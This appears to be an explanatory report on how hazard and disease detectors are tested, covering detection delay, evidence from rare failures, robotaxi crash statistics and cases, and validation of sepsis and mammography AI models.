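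The false alarm rate at 95% sensitivity, in the last row, is common in research on unfamiliar inputs. It is more informative than the area if the system needs a sensitivity close to 95%. Its meaning depends on which inputs a paper counts as positives. Many papers count the familiar inputs, and the figure is then the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor misses when it raises an alarm on 5% of familiar ones.

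ROC curves have another weakness when used to evaluate attack detectors. Testers normally use the same attacks at every threshold, but an adaptive attacker would redesign the attack each time the threshold moved. The curve, like an attack success rate (the share of attempts that work), describes only the attacks in the test. It might be more useful to compare the average time between false alarms with the most harm an attacker can do without triggering an alarm.

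### Time to detection

A hospital can usually treat a correct alarm as a success whether it arrives in one second or ten. For a car, the delay has to be converted into distance. A car travelling at speed v, with a delay t before it brakes and a deceleration a, needs this much road to stop:

*Stopping distance = v·t + v² / (2a)*

At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), a car braking firmly at 7 m/s² stops in about 13 metres, and each tenth of a second of delay before braking adds 1.3 metres. If a hazard detector recognised an object in half of all frames and the car braked only after three recognitions in a row, the average wait of 1.4 seconds would add almost 19 metres, more than the braking distance. At 60 mph, braking takes 51 metres and each tenth of a second of delay adds 2.7 metres.

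*Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) measures delay as the number of frames from an object's first appearance to its first correct detection, and assigns the longest possible delay to an object that is never detected. It compares detectors at the same false alarm rate, because lowering a detector's threshold can shorten its delay. *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (2019) found a flaw in an earlier approach, which compared detectors at the same precision (another name for predictive value). A detector that improves only on later frames gains precision, so a tester can lower its threshold and report a shorter delay. The paper instead fixes the number of false alarms relative to the number of real objects.

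Averages can mislead here too. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) tested software that warns of roadworks. Its warnings were early or late by a median of 1.3 seconds and a mean of 2.7 seconds. The mean is twice the median because a few errors were very large. At 55 mph, a vehicle travels 32 metres during a 1.3-second delay and 66 metres during a 2.7-second delay, so the few large errors need the most attention.

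In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB, radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, apparently early enough for a car travelling at 44 mph. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and it discarded her movement history each time. It did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second because Uber, worried about false alarms, had built in a pause to check the hazard or let the human operator take over.

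Judging from the recorded speeds, the car would have reached the point of impact at about 18 mph if the brakes had reached the software's limit of 7 m/s² as soon as it recognised the emergency. With the same braking after the one-second pause, it would have been going about 37 mph. Real brakes take time to reach full force, so the benefit would have been smaller. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash, with failings at Uber contributing. A tester could take "time to detection" to mean either 5.6 or 1.2 seconds before impact, but only the later time shows when the car could have begun to respond.

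### Weighing misses against false alarms

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector gets right, is a poor measure when threats are rare. With a base rate of 0.5%, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.5% accurate but misses every threat. The screening test with 90% sensitivity and specificity detects 90% of disease cases, yet it is only 90% accurate.

Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, while a severity-weighted score weights each by the harm it does. Suppose detectors A and B, each set to the threshold at which its curve bends, examine 100,000 cases at a base rate of 0.5%. A misses 95 threats and raises 995 false alarms, while B misses 5 and raises 18,905. B therefore avoids 90 misses but raises 17,910 more false alarms, or 199 for each miss avoided. B is better if a miss is more than 199 times as harmful as a false alarm. That may well be true when a miss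 is an aggressive cancer and a false alarm takes a few minutes of a radiologist's time. It is much less likely if every false alarm leads to a biopsy.

The harm from a detector's errors can also depend on when they happen. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) describes a way to choose a threshold by adding the expected damage from an attack, which depends on how long it goes undetected, to the losses from false alarms. Since an attack may do more damage at some times than at others, the best threshold can change during operation. For example, a car could in principle use a more sensitive threshold outside a school than on an empty road.

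Misses also differ in how much harm they cause. Piazzoni and colleagues ask how much it matters that the software mistook a cyclist for a pedestrian if the car braked anyway. Missing a pedestrian 80 metres away may cause no harm, while missing one eight metres away probably will. Weighting these errors by severity requires judgement, and a company can choose weights that favour its product, so it should publish the unweighted counts along with the weighted score.

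### How much evidence rare failures need

A detector with no failures in a test may still have a failure rate above zero. If the chance of failure is p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p reasonably consistent with a clean record, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. If an attack detector catches all 300 attacks in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate for similar attacks is about 1%.

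The uncertainty left by a clean record matters most when the result goes into another calculation. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, consider a test for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false positive, every positive result is correct. If its false positive rate is 1 in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are correct. Seeing no false positives in 13,000 people can't distinguish these two possibilities, and the rule of three allows a rate as high as 3 in 13,000, at which only 1.7% of positives would be correct. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that assuming the worst figure can backfire, because a doctor who assumed 1.7% might dismiss a patient who had the condition. They recommend starting from everything already known about the test and carrying the whole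 range of uncertainty through the calculation.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes were killing 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. One death during the test would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. If the fleet were in fact 20% safer than human drivers, the test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it.

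Testing for less serious failures takes much less driving because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock calculated 3.9 million failure-free miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Fleets have also grown well beyond 100 cars, and 3,000 cars on the same schedule would cover 275 million miles in five months. Driving enough miles is therefore less of an obstacle than it was, and it is easier than satisfying the assumptions behind the calculation.

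The 275-million-mile calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk, so driving that distance in sunny suburbs would reveal little about safety in snow. It also assumes that someone notices every failure, which is reasonable for deaths but doubtful when a car fails to detect a pedestrian who happens to step back. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about medicine, where "no serious adverse effects" may mean that nobody looked very hard. The death rate for human drivers also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock point out that it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a fleet that matched the 2013 rate might later be less safe than human drivers.

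The calculation also assumes that the cars stay the same, but software updates are meant to change how they behave. The failure rate may change too, so strictly the count of miles restarts from zero after each update. With monthly updates, each version would need to drive 275 million miles within a month. Developers can argue that the old miles still count because an update affected only parking, for example. They can also run the new version on recordings of old drives to look for changes. Both may be sensible, but confidence in the result then depends on an engineering argument as well as on the miles. A diagnostic model has the same problem whenever its maker retrains it.

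### Small test sets and subgroups

Many test sets contain only about 50 real threats, even when they contain thousands of harmless cases. If a detector finds 45 of the 50, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. A second detector that finds 41 has an interval from 69% to 90%, so the test is only weak evidence that the first is better. A tester needs about 384 threats to estimate a sensitivity near 90% to within three percentage points. At a base rate of 0.5%, collecting that many requires screening around 77,000 people.

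Extra frames don't solve this. A recording of 50 attacks may contain 10,000 frames, but because errors persist from one frame to the next, the evidence is much closer to 50 trials than to 10,000. An interval calculated from the frames would be too narrow. The same applies to many scans from one patient.

Dividing the cases into subgroups leaves even fewer in each. Suppose a model finds 450 of 500 cancers, for an overall sensitivity of 90%. That figure could hide a difference between one group of patients, in which the model found 414 of 450 cancers (92%), and another, in which it found 36 of 50 (72%). The interval for the smaller group runs from about 58% to 83%, so the size of the problem would be uncertain. Even if the model had found all 50 cancers in that group, its true miss rate could be as high as 6%, by the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety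 signals* notes that drug-safety specialists can apply the rule to age and gender groups, but warns that it can make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it is. A wide interval for a subgroup is a reason to collect more cases from it. Even if the difference between the groups isn't statistically significant, that doesn't show that the detector works equally well in both.

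## How is a self-driving vehicle's detection of road hazards tested?

Developers usually start with recorded drives, because replaying a recording is cheap and puts nobody at risk. They then move on to simulated traffic, test tracks and public roads. The later tests are closer to real driving, but testers can run fewer of them and have less control over what the car encounters.

### Recorded drives

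A recorded-data benchmark is a collection of camera images or lidar scans in which people have drawn a box around every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist. The tester runs the detector on the same data and compares its boxes with theirs. A detection usually counts as correct if the two boxes overlap enough:

*Overlap = area that both boxes share / total area that the two boxes cover*

If a pedestrian's box is 0.6 metres wide when seen from above, and the detector places it 0.2 metres too far to one side, the detected and true boxes share 0.4 metres of width and together cover 0.8 metres. The overlap is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, which is a common pass mark for pedestrians. The same error on a car 1.8 metres wide gives an overlap of 0.8. Overlap does not measure whether the detector put the pedestrian on the kerb or in the lane.

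Benchmarks then average such results over thousands of objects. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) argues that these averages hide particular failures and their consequences. Benchmarks also cover only the kinds of object that people labelled, so a detector's score may not drop if it misses a mattress in the road. And because the drives are recorded, benchmarks can't show how detecting a cyclist late would change when the car brakes.

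### Scenarios, simulators and test tracks

A scenario test sets up one situation, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, and checks how the vehicle handles it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. The system had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they checked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The tests also revealed previously unknown weaknesses in several dangerous situations.

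These results provide little evidence about commercial robotaxis, which run different software. They do show how much outsiders can find when they have access to a system. Nascimento and colleagues note that companies keep most driving software private, which limits this kind of independent testing.

Scenario tests cover only situations that someone thought to include, and passing one is weak evidence that the car can handle slightly different versions of the same situation. A car that stops for a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead may hit one who steps out at 15 metres. Testers therefore vary the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, the distance and the lighting. Ten values of each give 10,000 combinations, which is manageable in a simulator but not on a track.

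Simulators can also estimate a crash rate without millions of miles of uneventful driving, by making dangerous encounters more common and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once every 10,000 miles in real traffic, and a simulator stages one every 10 miles. Each simulated crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If the car crashes in 20 of 100 cut-ins over 1,000 simulated miles, the estimate is one such crash every 50,000 miles. But if cut-ins really happen every 2,000 miles, the true rate is five times higher. The estimate therefore depends on accurate data about how people drive, and on simulated drivers that react realistically to the car.

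Simulated sensor data tends to be cleaner than real data, which is affected by dirt, glare and spray. Track tests use real sensors, brakes and tyres, usually with dummies in place of people, but the number of runs is small. By the rule of three, 30 successful stops in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of about 10%, and that figure applies only to one dummy moving in one way in that day's weather.

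### Which detection errors cause crashes?

A closed-loop simulation can also measure how much a given detection error matters. In a framework first posted in October 2025, Nascimento and colleagues alter the information that perception software passes to the software that controls the car, rather than simulating a faulty camera or lidar. They call the resulting false perceptions "hallucinations" and the method "hallucination injection". The method reproduces only the effects of a fault, so it doesn't depend on the make of sensor or detector.

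In every run, the car approaches a junction without traffic lights from 250 metres away. Five vehicles with right of way are approaching on a one-way street at up to 54 km/h (34 mph). The car predicts the gaps between them, chooses the nearest gap it can reach within the speed limit and adjusts its speed to arrive in time. The run ends when the car crosses, collides or stops for good. There were six types of error:

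| Injected error | What the control software receives | Collision odds compared with no injection (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One real vehicle is absent | 5.20 times (3.91–6.88) |
| Blind region | Nothing in a strip 40° to 60° wide on the left | 4.92 times (3.69–6.54) |
| Angular drift | Vehicles appear 5° to 25° from their true direction | 2.52 times (1.94–3.27) |
| Phantom | A vehicle that does not exist | 2.23 times (1.53–3.17) |
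| Latency | Information about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds old | 1.81 times (1.11–2.81) |
| Linear drift | Distances to the junction wrong by up to 100% | 1.46 times (0.68–2.74) |

The experiment covered 200 combinations of error type, settings, probability (from 1% to 50%) and persistence, with about 50 runs of each. Intermittent errors could come and go during a run, while permanent ones lasted until the end. Another 8,695 baseline runs, which had ordinary sensor noise but no injected errors, brought the total to 18,356 simulations. Injecting errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09 (2.51–3.85). The baseline odds were about 1 in 100, so most runs with injected errors still ended without a collision.

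The effect of an error depended heavily on its details. A delay of 0.3 seconds had no significant effect, but a delay of 0.6 seconds tripled the odds. A 25° drift to the right multiplied the odds by seven, whereas no drift to the left had a significant effect. Hiding or inventing the third car in the line cut the odds to about a quarter of the baseline. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this reduction to the particular scenario, and the error may simply have led the car to choose a different gap.

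They also report that injection reduced the average closest distance to another vehicle from 8.62 to 7.02 metres. The injected errors can't explain all of this reduction, so something else must have differed between the baseline runs and the others. For permanent errors, each run had a 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% chance of containing an error. With about equal numbers of runs at each setting, only about 18% of these runs would have contained one. Even if the closest distance had been zero in all of those, the average would have fallen by only 1.57 metres, less than the 1.73 metres reported for permanent errors.

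The collision results look more reliable. The odds of a collision were not significantly different from the baseline when the probability of an error was 1% or 5%, but they were 8.53 times as high at 50%. The results may understate the danger of a missed detection, since many of the runs in that group never had one. A car that waited at the junction forever counted as collision-free, which probably makes the control software's response to phantom objects look better than it was. The experiment used one junction, simple control software and no pedestrians, so the ranking of errors might be different on a street with many pedestrians.

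### Crash rates on public roads

Tests on public roads cover the sensors, software and fallbacks together in unscripted traffic. The usual measure is crashes per million miles, compared with the rate for human drivers in the same places.

The newest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Do time of day and day of week matter*, which covers 127 million driverless Waymo miles up to September 2025. It is presumably one of the two Waymo studies on time and location that the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* had accepted, according to the company's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving an injury or an airbag deployment at every time of day and week examined. For serious or fatal injuries, the difference was significant only between midnight and 4 a.m. and on weekday evenings after 8 p.m.

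*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, compares Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million miles with human rates for eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections* reports that Waymo had 96% fewer of these collisions that caused an injury, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%, so its rate was probably between 1% and 13% of the human rate. Human Progress lists reductions of 92% for crashes involving pedestrians, 82% for cyclists, 82% for motorcyclists, 93% for single-vehicle crashes and 74% for side impacts.

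The most common objection to comparing robotaxis with human drivers is that they drive under different conditions. Robotaxis keep to certain cities and roads, and they may drive more at night than most people do. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were 2.00 to 4.82 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.67 to 6.23 times on weekends. If a robotaxi fleet does more of its driving at night than people do, comparing it with the overall average makes it look less safe than it is. Adjusting for this is difficult because records of human mileage are much less detailed than crash records.

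The age of the cars could bias the comparison in the other direction. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) argues that robotaxis should be compared with newer cars, which have better driver-assistance systems. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo had already done this using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with the latest cars, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference, at least in insurance claims.

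Much of this evidence comes from Waymo. Peer reviewers can catch a bad method, but they don't normally investigate the crashes themselves. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, did its own study and found 68% fewer crashes. TechSpot reports that Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles but slightly higher in Austin, apparently because it had driven few miles there.

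TechSpot also notes that companies have to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage, but outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for a company that doesn't. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types for driverless cars with the mix for human drivers. If intersection crashes fall more than other crashes, they make up a smaller share of the total. This comparison can show which situations a system handles relatively well, but not whether it crashes less often overall.

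The result also depends on which outcome is counted. An early comparison over 7.1 million miles found that Waymo vehicles had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers, but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes. People often don't report minor crashes, while robotaxi companies have to report many of theirs, so the comparison needs a correction for unreported human crashes. Deaths are much less likely to go unreported, but they are also much rarer. Waymo's running tally shows 0.01 crashes with serious or worse injuries per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is about one per 100 million miles, so the estimate depends on a few crashes.

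Waymo's total reached 200 million miles in February 2026, short of the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed. At that winter's pace, it would have passed 275 million by the summer, but not all of those miles would have been driven with the same software.

A car can have a very good crash record and still fail to detect hazards or respond to them properly. For example, illegally passing a stopped school bus doesn't add to the crash rate if no child is crossing. Such violations nevertheless led NHTSA to open a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). To find out what went wrong inside the car, investigators need its sensor data and a record of its decisions, which a crash count doesn't include.

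### Seeing a hazard and responding to it

Two older crashes, one involving an Uber self-driving car and the other a Cruise robotaxi, show how a car can detect something and still respond badly. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024.

In the Uber crash in Tempe in 2018, the car tracked the woman until it hit her but never classified her as a pedestrian. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

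| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
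| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the software changed its label for the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown her walking towards the car's lane. If it had kept them, the wrong labels might have done little harm. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. It would have needed about 28 metres to stop at the software's braking limit of 7 m/s².

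The software's response was also badly designed. After the one-second pause, it would apply its maximum braking only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car was still travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's emergency braking. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to apply maximum braking even when a collision is unavoidable.

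A benchmark that scored each frame separately might have counted many of this detector's bounding boxes as correct. A closed-loop test in which someone pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk would have been much more likely to expose the fault.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and followed its usual routine of pulling over, with the woman underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet, according to *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record*. Pulling over is reasonable after many minor collisions, but it was disastrous here because the software had misidentified what the car had hit and where. A test that ends at impact, as the hallucination-injection runs did, can't reveal this kind of failure.

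The Santa Monica collision of January 2026 is harder to judge. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's later account, which draws on video, describes five vehicles queued at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and crossed between it and the SUV in front. The Waymo was in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph one.

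Waymo argues that its car responded better than a person would have. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Responds Regarding Child Hit By Robotaxi* (2026) quotes the company's claim that, according to a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph, compared with under 6 mph for the Waymo. The claim compares reactions once the child appeared, and presumably assumes the driver would also have been going 17 mph. A careful driver might have approached a line of cars outside a school more slowly.

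A rough calculation suggests that the Waymo would have stopped before reaching the child if it had been traveling at 15 mph instead of 17, assuming she appeared at the same distance and the car braked equally hard. With constant braking, the distance needed to slow from one speed to another is proportional to the difference between their squares. The distance in which the Waymo slowed from 17 to 6 mph would therefore have been enough to stop it completely from √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph.

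NHTSA's investigation covers how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones at drop-off times, and the response after impact. The agency's questions, reproduced in Waymo's reply, include how the cars recognise children and groups of children, and how often each car has driven through a school zone. The NTSB's preliminary account, released on 3 March 2026, gives no probable cause, and as of early December neither agency has announced a conclusion.

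## How is a diagnostic system's detection of disease tested?

Developers usually first test a diagnostic model on stored scans or patient records. Stronger evidence comes from tests at hospitals that had no part in developing the model, studies in which doctors read cases with its help, and randomised trials, which assign patients by chance to care with or without it.

| Test | Errors it can expose | Errors it can leave hidden |
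|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Disease the model can't recognise even in familiar data | Dependence on one hospital's patients, equipment or record-keeping |
| Outside hospitals | Accuracy that doesn't carry over to new patients | Good advice that doctors don't use |
| Doctors reading cases | Correct alarms that doctors ignore, wrong ones they follow | Problems that appear only under a normal workload |
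| Randomised trial | Care that finds no more disease, or does more harm, than before | Rare harms, and effects that take longer than the trial to appear |

### Deciding who had the disease

All of these tests compare the system's results with a reference diagnosis, which may be wrong. For cancer, a biopsy is usually fairly reliable. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, has no similarly reliable test, so researchers identify it from combinations of laboratory results, symptoms and treatments.

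Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. Depending on the definition, 1.2%, 2.0% or 2.9% of the visits involved sepsis, and the area under the ROC curve for Epic's sepsis model was 0.94, 0.85 or 0.89. The patients and the model's scores were the same each time, so the differences came entirely from the definition.

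Some patients also never have a confirming test. Suppose 100 people in a study have cancer and a model flags 80 of them. If only flagged patients have a biopsy, every cancer on record is one the model found, and its sensitivity appears to be 100%. If ten of the other 20 patients later fall ill and get a diagnosis, the figure drops to 80 out of 90, or 89%, which is still higher than the true 80%. Sepsis studies have a similar gap. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, note that their definition of sepsis counted only patients who eventually had cultures and antibiotics. It left out patients whose sepsis was never treated, whom an alarm might have helped most.

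Breast screening programmes look for missed cancers by following women for a year or more after a clear mammogram. Researchers count cancers that appear before the next screening, called interval cancers, as misses. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 37 (31%). Many interval cancers were therefore not visible to any reader at the time. Follow-up may also fail to reveal a slow-growing tumour that a reader did overlook. Follow-up is more reliable for comparing two groups than for measuring the true sensitivity of screening in either group, because these errors affect both groups.

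### The Epic sepsis model at outside hospitals

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Its area under the curve was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alarm in 18% of the stays but detected only 843 of 2,552 cases of sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Doctors had been slow to give antibiotics in only 183 of the cases it detected.

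About 12% of the alarms were correct. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, doctors would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case of sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alarm. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic’s sepsis prediction model* puts the number at 109 if doctors responded to every alarm and looked for sepsis occurring within the next four hours.

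The outside test exposed a fault in how Epic had defined the disease. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well partly by detecting treatment that doctors had already started. A test on stored data with the same definition would have counted these detections as successes.

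Epic replied that the Michigan team had chosen a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. But a higher threshold would have lowered the sensitivity, which was already only 33%, without changing the area under the curve. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at another health system, where use of the model was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Deaths matter more than detection accuracy, although the association could have other causes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports areas under the curve elsewhere ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, so testing at one outside hospital isn't enough to judge the model.

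In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each health system can tune on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To make the results comparable, they set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Area under the curve | Threshold (0–100) | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
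| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. At the same sensitivity, only 7% to 14% of the old version's alarms were correct. But thresholds differed so much between sites that one hospital couldn't safely copy another's setting. MetroHealth had the highest area under the curve but a lower predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was less common among its patients. Doctors would still get 21 to 35 alarms, many of them false, for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours.

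The 60% sensitivity is also less impressive than it looks because the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, when no blood count was available. It did so because Epic advises against relying on the model in that situation. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model gave no useful warning for them, it caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

Wong and colleagues also point out that the model was already in use when they tested it. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so some false alarms could have been counted as correct. Dutta and colleagues avoided this with a silent test, in which the model scored patients every 15 minutes but clinicians never saw the scores. Neither study could show whether the alarms saved lives. As of August 2025, more than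 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### From an accurate model to better care

An accurate model may not make doctors more accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, the only result that a test of the model by itself would have given. Studies like this can also show whether doctors follow wrong advice, but they usually use a selected set of cases, and the answers don't affect any patients.

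The evidence is much stronger for breast screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

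Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the cancers found, recalls and workload. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added two years of follow-up in January 2026, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers:

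| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. It led to 83 more recalls and 76 more detected cancers, a very high yield for a screening programme.

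The result for interval cancers is less certain. Lund University reports 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed mainly to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, which its designers defined in advance as an increase of no more than 20%. The upper limit of 18% is just within that margin, so the trial supports reducing the number of readings, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

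Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338 / (338 + 82) for the AI group, so finding more cancers raises it whether or not the women benefit. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 or so would presumably have turned up at a later screening or never caused harm. Of the 76, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into surrounding tissue and might never have done so. Finding a small invasive cancer early may save a woman's life, but treating a harmless one exposes her to unnecessary surgery. As Sánchez notes, MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis.

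The randomised MASAI trial tested version 1.7 of its software, which the maker has since updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on stored mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top risk score to 93.5% of cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share hardly changed (44.5% and 45.0%). The update looks like an improvement, but this evidence comes from the first kind of test in the sequence, and the trial's results strictly apply only to version 1.7.

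*NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (The Cancer Letter, 2026) reports that a larger UK trial, EDITH, has started recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women. It will run at 30 sites, and at least one radiologist will still read every mammogram, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026). With that many women, and assuming similar cancer rates and equal groups, a 12% reduction in interval cancers like MASAI's would have a confidence interval of very roughly 1% to 22%, just enough to distinguish it from no reduction.

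### Averages that hide a failing subgroup

A model can do well on average while failing a group of patients that nobody examined separately. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this hidden stratification. Their clearest example is a model that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays with an area under the curve of 0.87. A radiologist reviewed its errors and found that many of the missed cases were patients without a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air.

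A chest drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, so a patient who has one already has a diagnosis. In the test data, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. The area under the curve was 0.94 for these and only 0.77 for the untreated ones, which are the cases a hospital most needs to find. The model had apparently learned to use the tube as a clue. (The overall figure is a little odd. If the test compared both groups with the same healthy X-rays, it should have been about 0.91, but this doesn't explain the gap between the groups.)

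Dividing the results by age or sex would probably not have revealed the problem. Specialists can label clinically important subgroups in advance, but they have to think of the right ones. Someone can also review the model's errors, as the radiologist did here, but this works only if the reviewer spots the pattern.

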